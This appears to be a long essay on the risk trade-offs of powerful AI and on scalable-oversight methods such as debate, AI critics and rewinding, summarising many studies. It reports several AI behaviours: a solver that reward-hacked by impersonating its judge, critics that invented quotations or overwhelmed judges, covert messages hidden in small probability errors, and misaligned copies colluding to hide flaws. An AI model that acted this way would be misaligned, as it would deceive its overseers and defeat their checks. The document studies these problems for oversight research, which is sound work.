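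*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the harm of delaying technology with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Bostrom argued that people could in principle settle other galaxies, so each year of delay means that a vast number of lives are never lived. But he thought reducing existential risk mattered far more. He calculated that reducing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million. This conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist as fully as people who are alive now.

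### How much risk economic growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He set the growth rate extraordinarily high to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

In his model, people should continue as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Growth of 10% and a risk of 1% give a ratio of 10, so people should start. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and they should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

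How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, and people should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

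Jones also considers a risk that people take only once, when they first adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the "Longer lives" case, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
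| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk in the middle row is only 7.1%, even though the gamble is for unlimited wealth, because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. If the average American's wellbeing is now 6, even infinite consumption can only raise it to 7, so she should risk at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2% a year, which is the checkable substitute here, would eventually give her half of that gain anyway (after discounting for the delay), so the acceptable risk halves to one in fourteen.

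Longer lives change the result because their benefit has no such ceiling in the model. A person who lives twice as long gets twice as many good years, and extinction would take away the same kind of years. When Jones discounts later years less heavily, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2, but with longer lives it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

These results show how much the answer varies with assumptions that nobody can measure well. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since either gives each person a 10% chance of dying. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. His model leaves out safety research that could lower the risk over time, though he acknowledges that such research might make it best to wait. He cites work by Daron Acemoglu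 and Todd Lensman, who found that delaying a transformative technology may be best when its harms are partly irreversible.

Small changes in such models can matter. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's model to allow for a pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction because the code had missed the best choice in some cases. With the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile for some settings.

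Jones thinks AI is most likely to threaten extinction in the same cases where it could greatly raise living standards. The loss from extinction is the same in each case, so in the threshold model *L* stays fixed while *p* falls as *U* rises. If *L* is 100, a task worth 100 has a threshold of only 0.52, but *p* is still below that threshold if the ability needed for the task lowers it to 0.5.

### Counting only the living

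In 2026 Bostrom considered delay again, this time from the standpoint of people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 more years. If it kills everyone at once with probability *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when

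$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

The threshold formula gives the same answer. If immediate death counts as zero years, *U* is 1,400, *C* is 40 and *L* is 0, so *p* only has to exceed 2.9%. Under this argument, such high risks are acceptable because a living person cannot lose more than the years she has left, however much she could gain. If future generations count too, the possible loss includes everything they would have had, and Bostrom's reasoning from 2003 applies instead.

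The 97% figure also depends on how much people care about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom calls medium, the limit falls to about 44% under his formulas, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people die in the meantime. If *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

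$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the population would die during the wait who would have survived the launch. Starting from a risk of 50%, it takes 9.4 years to reach that level. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, people should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3.4%. If it removes 1% a year, waiting gains so little that they should launch at once, even at 50%.

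In more detailed versions of his analysis, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. The best policy is then often to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or into military programmes, or become permanent by accident. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

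Many readers rejected the starting point. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people alive now want other things besides years of good life for themselves, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the paper's starting point the correct view of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a better view and is therefore worth working out separately.

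A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that misused or badly aligned AI could do something worse than kill people, such as keep them in permanent servitude. The possible loss then has no limit. If the bad outcome lasted 1,400 years, each as bad as a good year would be good, *L* would be 1,400 and the threshold for *p* would rise from 2.9% to 51.4%.

Jones and Bostrom both ask whether to have very powerful AI at all, so they compare it with a world that has little or none of its benefits. Limiting AI to tasks people can check would leave a much better alternative. If checkable medical AI could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97.1% to 85.7%. Bostrom similarly writes that anti-ageing treatments from more specialised AI could justify waiting considerably longer. In one of his scenarios, with a starting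 risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall before launch to the level he expects from superintelligence.

### When nobody can estimate the odds

The threshold is useful only with an estimate of *p*, and people have little evidence about *p* when they can't check the work. Jones describes the yearly risks in his first model as "completely made up". Experts can also be badly wrong about dangerous technology that they understand fairly well. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and the unexpected fallout caused deaths and serious radiation exposure.

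A developer can still use the threshold by working out how confident she would need to be and asking whether anything could justify that confidence. Jones does this in his second model, which gives the highest acceptable risk without assuming what the actual risk is. Suppose a developer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99. For a single decision, only the average of 0.745 matters. That is enough for a task with a threshold of 0.52 but not for one with a threshold of 0.913, so her uncertainty about *p* is a reason to avoid only the second task.

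Showing that a system meets a high threshold also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that more than 10/11 of a system's outputs are good, she would have to confirm that 32 randomly chosen outputs are all good. If the possible loss is a thousand times the value, she would have to confirm about 3,000. For an uncheckable task, she may be unable to confirm even one.

Bostrom includes deliberately weak safety tests in one of his models. A system with a 10% risk of catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, and a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If the two risks are equally likely at first, a system would have to pass 20 tests in a row before the lower risk became ten times as likely as the higher one. In his eight scenarios, testing never changes the average risk at launch by more than 3.6 percentage points, and in some it raises the risk slightly because good results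 lead people to launch sooner.

Riskier systems fail even these tests more often. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that estimates of *p* for uncheckable work may be too high rather than merely uncertain, since the models became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. Such errors lead to large losses when the stakes are high. If *U* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, someone who believes that *p* is 0.95 when it is really 0.90 will expect an average gain of 45 units but will actually lose an average of 10.

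### Value that nobody can confirm

Good work may bring no benefit if nobody can recognise it. Suppose an AI system produces a research plan that would make the next generation of AI safe, along with three others that are just as persuasive but would not work. Experts choosing at random would follow the good plan a quarter of the time, so even if the other plans did no harm, the good one would be worth 25 on average rather than 100. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 4, the threshold would rise from 0.52 to 0.83.

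But people can benefit from something without confirming that it works. Effective medicines helped patients recover long before anyone ran a controlled trial, and a defence can make a city safer even if no attacker ever tests it. The model also already accounts for the possibility that the work is bad through *p*, so rejecting all unconfirmed value would count that possibility twice.

The more serious problem is that people may overestimate *U*, and nothing will correct them. A company that sells strategic advice has a reason to overstate its value. If *L* is 100 and the company persuades a client that advice worth 10 is worth 100, the client's threshold falls from 0.945 to 0.52. The client will then accept advice that is far too unreliable, and may never find out.

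This matters less for the benefits that Jones and Bostrom discuss, because people would notice if they became 55 times as rich or were still healthy at 150. In those cases the uncheckable part is the decision to release the system, which affects *p*. Overestimates are most dangerous for advice about the distant future.

### Who gains and who bears the loss

Adding up gains and losses can hide the fact that they fall on different people. Suppose a task has a value of 100, a possible loss of 1,000 and a substitute worth 4. For society as a whole, using the AI is better than the substitute only if its probability of success is above a threshold of 0.913. If the developer would receive half the value of either the task or the substitute but bear only a hundredth of the loss, its figures are 50, 10 and 2, and its threshold is 0.2. The developer could therefore profit on average from work that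 is far too dangerous for everyone else. Any limit on tasks would have to overcome this incentive, among others.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that could cause extinction. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He therefore worries that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk, because a technique that makes a launch safer could also persuade someone to launch sooner.

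People without a stake in an AI company also have different interests from one another. In Bostrom's example of a 20-year life extension, suppose that an 80-year-old has 8 years left and a 10-year-old has 70. To maximise their own life expectancy, the 80-year-old should accept any risk below 71%, but the child should accept only a risk below 22%. Interests also vary with income. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse to use the AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much should want to use it until her consumption reaches 86% of the present American average.

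Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are worse off favours launching superintelligence sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But they would be exposed to the risk whether they accepted it or not. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, though he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

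For ordinary tasks, society can often make the developer bear more of the loss. If a court would make the developer in the example pay for all the harm its system causes, the developer's own figures become 50, 1,000 and 2, and its threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.954. That is slightly stricter than society's threshold, because the developer still receives only half of the value. This works only if somebody can show that the system caused the harm and the developer can afford to pay. No company could compensate people for a global catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

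## Methods that extend what people can check

Better checking would change several numbers in the decision model. If overseers catch more bad work before anyone uses it, the work they accept is more likely to be good, so *p* rises. When they can check a task they couldn't check before, developers can add it to the checkable substitute, so *C* rises too. Most proposed methods use AI to help overseers, and they differ mainly in how much overseers have to trust that help.

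### Breaking a task into smaller questions

An overseer who cannot judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two methods that use this idea. In factored cognition, a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant, and developers train a new assistant to give the same answers alone. The person then uses copies of the new assistant to answer harder questions.

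The directors of the company with the AI chief executive could judge the factory closure this way. They might ask what the factory earned last year, what its equipment would sell for and which customers would leave. An accountant can check the earnings against the ledger, and a sales manager can phone the customers. But if the case for closing depends on 50 answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, there is only a 61% chance that all 50 are right. To raise that to 95%, each answer would need a 99.9% chance of being right.

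Some of the smaller questions may also be hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately made to misbehave. Experts may disagree about how relevant that experiment is to assessing the next AI system. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

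### AI-written criticism

An AI critic can point out faults so that the overseer doesn't have to find them herself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models produced work that was harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. Whether overseers can keep up therefore depends partly on which effect grows faster.

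Elasky and colleagues tested critics with five pairs of AI models, each with a stronger model and a weaker judge. The stronger model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic (another copy of the stronger model) said whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions after reading only the proposer's defence.

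The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected good solutions about as often as before. Critics helped only if they were better than the judge at recognising bad solutions and the judge tested their objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Letting the models answer each other's arguments had no measurable benefit, so a single round of criticism worked as well and took less computation.

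Critics can be wrong too. An overseer who cannot judge a piece of work may also be unable to judge an objection to it, and may need someone else to point out any flaw in the objection.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this exchange of objections into a game. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers train both systems on the verdicts. After training, they can answer questions without debating each one.

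Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because the debaters pick out the considerations that matter most. Debate depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

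A debate can also reduce a large claim to one small fact. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI debater, Alice, claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a thousand. At each step, Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, chooses a half where he says the count is wrong.

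| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 513–768 | 39 | 38 |
| 641–768 | 21 | 20 |
| 641–704 | 12 | 11 |
| 641–672 | 7 | 6 |
| 657–672 | 3 | 2 |
| 665–672 | 1 | 0 |
| 665–668 | 1 | 0 |
| 667–668 | 1 | 0 |
| 667 | 1 | 0 |

Since Alice's total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves must also be wrong, however she divides the total. After ten steps, she is left claiming that 667 is prime. The judge divides it by 23, gets 29 and awards the debate to Bob, having checked ten additions and one number. For primes up to a billion billion, the judge would need only about 60 steps. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to challenge and would have lost.

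Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that has to finish in a reasonable time, which roughly means that its running time may not double each time the question gets one digit longer. Working alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can also settle problems such as factoring a large number. If a second AI system can object, the judge can settle harder problems still, because the first system wins only if its answer survives every objection the second could make.

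As the debaters take more turns, the range of problems a judge can check grows until it includes every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE. It includes perfect play in Go, if the number of turns is limited. A novice cannot tell whether an opening move is good, but she can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

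Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on the questions that reach her. It also requires a problem in which any wrong answer can be traced to a false statement about some part of it. If a count of the primes in a range is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too. But a decision to close a factory could be a mistake even if every statement in its defence is true, because both debaters might have missed something.

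### Flaws that nobody can find

In practice, a debater may know an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions.

For example, Alice might claim that a number has no factors apart from 1 and itself, when it is in fact the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong, but he cannot find the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks in the same way, and they continue until one number is left. This takes more than 3,000 guesses, so Bob will almost certainly end up disputing a number that isn't a factor, and he will lose. Alice can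 do this without knowing the factors herself.

In this case, the judge could run the fast test herself. Most arguments have no such test. Bob cannot win just by insisting that the argument contains a mistake, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. The perfect debaters in the complexity result avoid the problem because they have enough computing power to find the factors.

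Judges in a debate could decline to decide when an argument is too tangled. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) proposes that judges give probabilities instead of verdicts, so that they can report low confidence. In the worst case, they would decide only when one side had proved its case. This would protect them from being confidently wrong, but it would leave many tasks uncheckable.

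In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) restrict debaters to arguing about the result of a procedure that people have specified in advance and whose individual steps a person could judge. One debater, Alice, carries out the procedure, and the other, Bob, stops her if she gets a step wrong. Bob can find a mistake by repeating the steps, so he needs only moderate computing power even if Alice has vastly more. This solves the problem for questions that people can turn into such a procedure, but it does not help with a decision that an AI system reached from millions of faint patterns.

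In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to locate the mistake. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob could give similar probabilities to the two ranges. If Alice doesn't know where the factors are, she cannot reliably show that his estimates are wrong. The guarantee holds only if small changes in the estimates would not reverse the conclusion, so it excludes arguments that depend on finely balanced evidence.

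### Experiments with human and AI judges

Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that received only a few pixels from each image, and the debaters chose which ones. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave people exam questions and long passages to read under time pressure. People who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than unaided people or the chatbot alone. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

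Much of this improvement may have come from the quotations. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including maths, programming and logic. When the judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than on their own. Debate may therefore help a director who has not read a contract more than one who has read it and still doesn't know whether to sign.

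In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested how debate affects people's existing beliefs. They chose ten little-known developments in science and technology and wrote pairs of true and false statements about them. Non-experts picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

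An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, since a coin toss would be right half the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also argue that the benefit extended to related questions, but that improvement was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

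The failure of the single adviser matters because people usually use AI as a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this setup to a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments with human advisers, judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Such training could make them more honest or better at exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers but, in the main comparison, used them only to measure the results.

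In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution, while in debate training another copy of the stronger model criticised the solution first. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Under ordinary training, the solver soon learned to cheat. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

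Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse with debate. Developers who have the right answers can stop ordinary training at its peak, but on a task they cannot check, they would not know when the peak had passed.

Debate training also taught the critic some bad habits. Without a length limit, it wrote so much that it overwhelmed the judge and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, but these also made subtle mistakes harder to explain. They think debate training without such restrictions will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it received more reward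 for objecting.

With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply largely made up for the judge's weakness, whereas replies made no difference in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions accurately when rewarded for that alone. A critic may therefore be able to recognise a wrong solution but still fail to persuade the judge that it is wrong.

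These are the most encouraging results so far for training with debate, but the tasks all had definite answers, and the judge and debaters were similar AI models. A human overseer assessing a company's strategy would have no definite answer to rely on and might have very different weaknesses from an AI judge.

### Rhetoric and selective truth

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way debaters argue can sway human judges. They created debates about detective stories in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, unnecessary length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

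The rewritten arguments shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The study applied the techniques to both truthful and false accusations, but it was too small to confirm the effect of any one technique. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller. On the other hand, nobody had trained the debaters against human judges, and such training could make them much more persuasive.

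*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems cooperate instead of competing, working together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The systems are then not rewarded for winning by rhetoric, but they also have less incentive to expose each other's mistakes.

Even debaters who tell the truth can influence a judge in ways she did not ask for. Suppose the directors want to know whether a supplier broke a contract. An AI debater has ten facts that show the supplier did, and presents the four that also make the purchasing manager look careless. The directors reach the right verdict about the supplier, but they now distrust the manager.

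*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a debater tries to win but also has a hidden aim, so it chooses the winning arguments that best serve that aim. The paper applies the model to doubly-efficient debate, in which debaters report probabilities and the rules tolerate small errors.

Small errors in a debater's reports could carry a message. Suppose every step in a procedure has two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 1, but a debater reports the probability of a 1 as 50.5% to convey one message or 49.5% to convey another. The rules then draw each outcome using the reported probability. One outcome reveals almost nothing, but after 40,000 steps there would be about 20,200 ones in the first case and 19,800 in the second. Someone who knew what to look for could then identify the message about 98% of the time.

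Holland and colleagues show that the hidden information can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even if each error is too small to affect the verdict. They propose that the opponent also look for errors that persist in one direction over many steps, though this gives the judge more to check. Their result concerns the information a debate contains, and they did not test whether that information would change anyone's beliefs. The hidden information is still a serious concern with an AI chief executive, because the directors would rely on the same system for thousands of decisions.

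### Checking a system that nobody trusts

The guarantees for debate assume that one of the two systems argues for the right answer. Developers may not want to rely on this if they are suspicious of all their models. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the assumption for some kinds of calculation, but requires much more work from the overseer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces that work by returning an AI system to an earlier state, so that it forgets everything that happened afterwards.

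The system first works out a complete record of its calculation, including the answers it predicts a person would give to any questions along the way. The overseer saves the system's state, asks for one entry in the record, then restores the saved state before asking for another. Restoring the state erases the system's memory of her earlier questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to make a false record look consistent. The record is encoded so that errors are easy to detect from a few entries. The overseer also picks some of the predicted human answers at random and compares them with a person's actual answers.

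Guan and colleagues suggest using this method to check an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. So far they have tested it only on much simpler calculations, with a program that recognises handwritten digits standing in for human judgement. The largest calculation used this program about 67 million times, but the overseer had to use it only about 76 times. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was less than one in a trillion.

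The method works only if changing a small share of the human answers would not change the conclusion. It might work for finding a pattern of late payments across thousands of invoices, but not for finding a single forged signature. If a wrong conclusion requires at least 1% of the human answers to be wrong, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer. If one wrong answer in a million is enough, the same chance requires about 3 million checks. The method also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not rewind, as an agent with internet access might.

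### Whether safe assistants have to come first

Krueger's main objection to scalable oversight is that it is circular. In an addition to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, he compares it to a proof by induction with no base case. Developers would argue that a new system is safe because a safe assistant helped them check it, but they have not yet shown how to build a safe assistant.

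In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, the speaker hopes to use AI as a tool rather than an authority, so that every answer people rely on ultimately rests on something a person fully understood. In Leike's example, an engineer can confirm a reported bug for herself, even if she doesn't trust the AI that found it.

A person cannot check a critic's silence the way she can check a flaw it reports. Silence is good evidence that the work is sound only if the critic could have found any flaws and would have reported them. Debate rewards the critic for finding flaws, which is better than asking it to be honest. But the two debaters may be copies of one model, and if that model is misaligned, both might avoid mentioning a flaw that serves their shared aims. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest when people accept work because an AI reviewer raised no concerns,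 as companies increasingly do with code.

Developers could instead start with a model weak enough for people to assess unaided, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue step by step. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this kind of chain in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side oversees the other, and measured the models' general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger. In chess, a player with that advantage is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games.

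| Game | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden security flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

These rates assume the best number of intermediate steps, and they fall further as the gap grows. If developers had to cross two such gaps in debate, each with the same independent chance of success, they would cross both only 27% of the time. The games are artificial, so the percentages are not forecasts for real systems. But they show that a good base case would not be enough if errors accumulate along the chain.

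Rewinding answers Krueger's objection most directly, because the overseer does not have to trust any AI system. For now, it works only for calculations that people can write out in full and whose results do not depend on a few crucial judgements.

### Evidence that overlaps

Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods do not show people how to combine related evidence. Debate works best on a chain of deductions, where a false conclusion requires a false step and the judge can settle the dispute by checking that step. An assessment of whether an AI system is safe to release instead combines many results that each make safety somewhat more or less likely.

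In the earlier example, ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a system is safe as if it is scheming. A debater could point out that all ten rely on the same theory, but the judge would still have to decide how much to discount them, and no single fact would settle that. If the ten count as three independent papers, the odds are 8 to 1 that the system is safe, and there is an 11% chance that it is scheming. If they count as five, the odds are 32 to 1 and the chance is 3%.

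Checking pairs of papers for overlap is not enough either, because the evidence in three or more papers can overlap even when no two of them do. For example, two tosses of a fair coin give three facts: the first result, the second result, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. A full check of ten papers would therefore have to cover all 1,013 groups of two or more.

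Adding more AI judges may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small AI models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. Carro and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement from larger groups of AI judges, although a weighted vote helped people.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the problem. People could ask an AI system to choose the most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice. AI could instead produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Developers could score these studies by how well another AI system can predict the original conclusions from them, and people could then examine the studies closely. Safety engineers also use diagrams that show how different pieces of evidence depend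 on one another. None of these ideas has yet solved the problem, but the problem does little to weaken the case for debate in mathematics or programming, where one disputed step can often settle the answer.

### Saving time and going beyond human judgement

A method can save an overseer time on work she could eventually have checked herself, or it can let her confirm answers she could never have confirmed without it, however long she spent. The evidence that methods save time is much stronger.

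*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that result and the two earlier ones it depends on. If the calculation has a billion simple logical steps, she needs about 33 bits of information, 30 to locate the disputed step and 3 to check it.

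The judge could have done the whole calculation herself if she had enough time. The same is true of every problem in PSPACE, since by definition a patient clerk with a reasonable amount of paper could solve it, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. The complexity result therefore concerns questions that would take far more time than the judge has, and it assumes that she can understand and judge each step. In practice, saving that much time would still make many uncheckable tasks checkable, including very long proofs and large programs.

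Debate cannot fix a mistake in the basic judgements it relies on. If physicists had used it in 1870 to work out how light travels, the judge would probably have accepted the aether, because every expert she could consult believed in it. A good debater might have proposed an experiment, but someone would still have had to run it. Debate also cannot settle how many jobs a town should give up for cleaner air, though it could expose a false estimate of the pollution.

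Even a partial extension of what people can check would be valuable. If AI does its share of alignment research ten times as fast as people would, cutting the share people must do themselves from 20% to 10% would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 5.3 times. The decision to release a new system would probably be among the last parts people could hand over, because it depends on overlapping evidence.

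## Whether work can be trusted without being checked

Even with debate, criticism and rewinding, overseers cannot check some work, and someone still has to decide whether to act on it. People often make such decisions about each other's work. A patient who agrees to brain surgery cannot assess the surgeon's plan, and if she recovers badly, she may never learn whether he made a mistake. Her trust in him may still be reasonable. Whether anyone could reasonably trust an AI system in the same way depends on what justifies her trust.

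### How people choose experts they cannot judge

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, assessments of their expertise by qualified people (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their past record.

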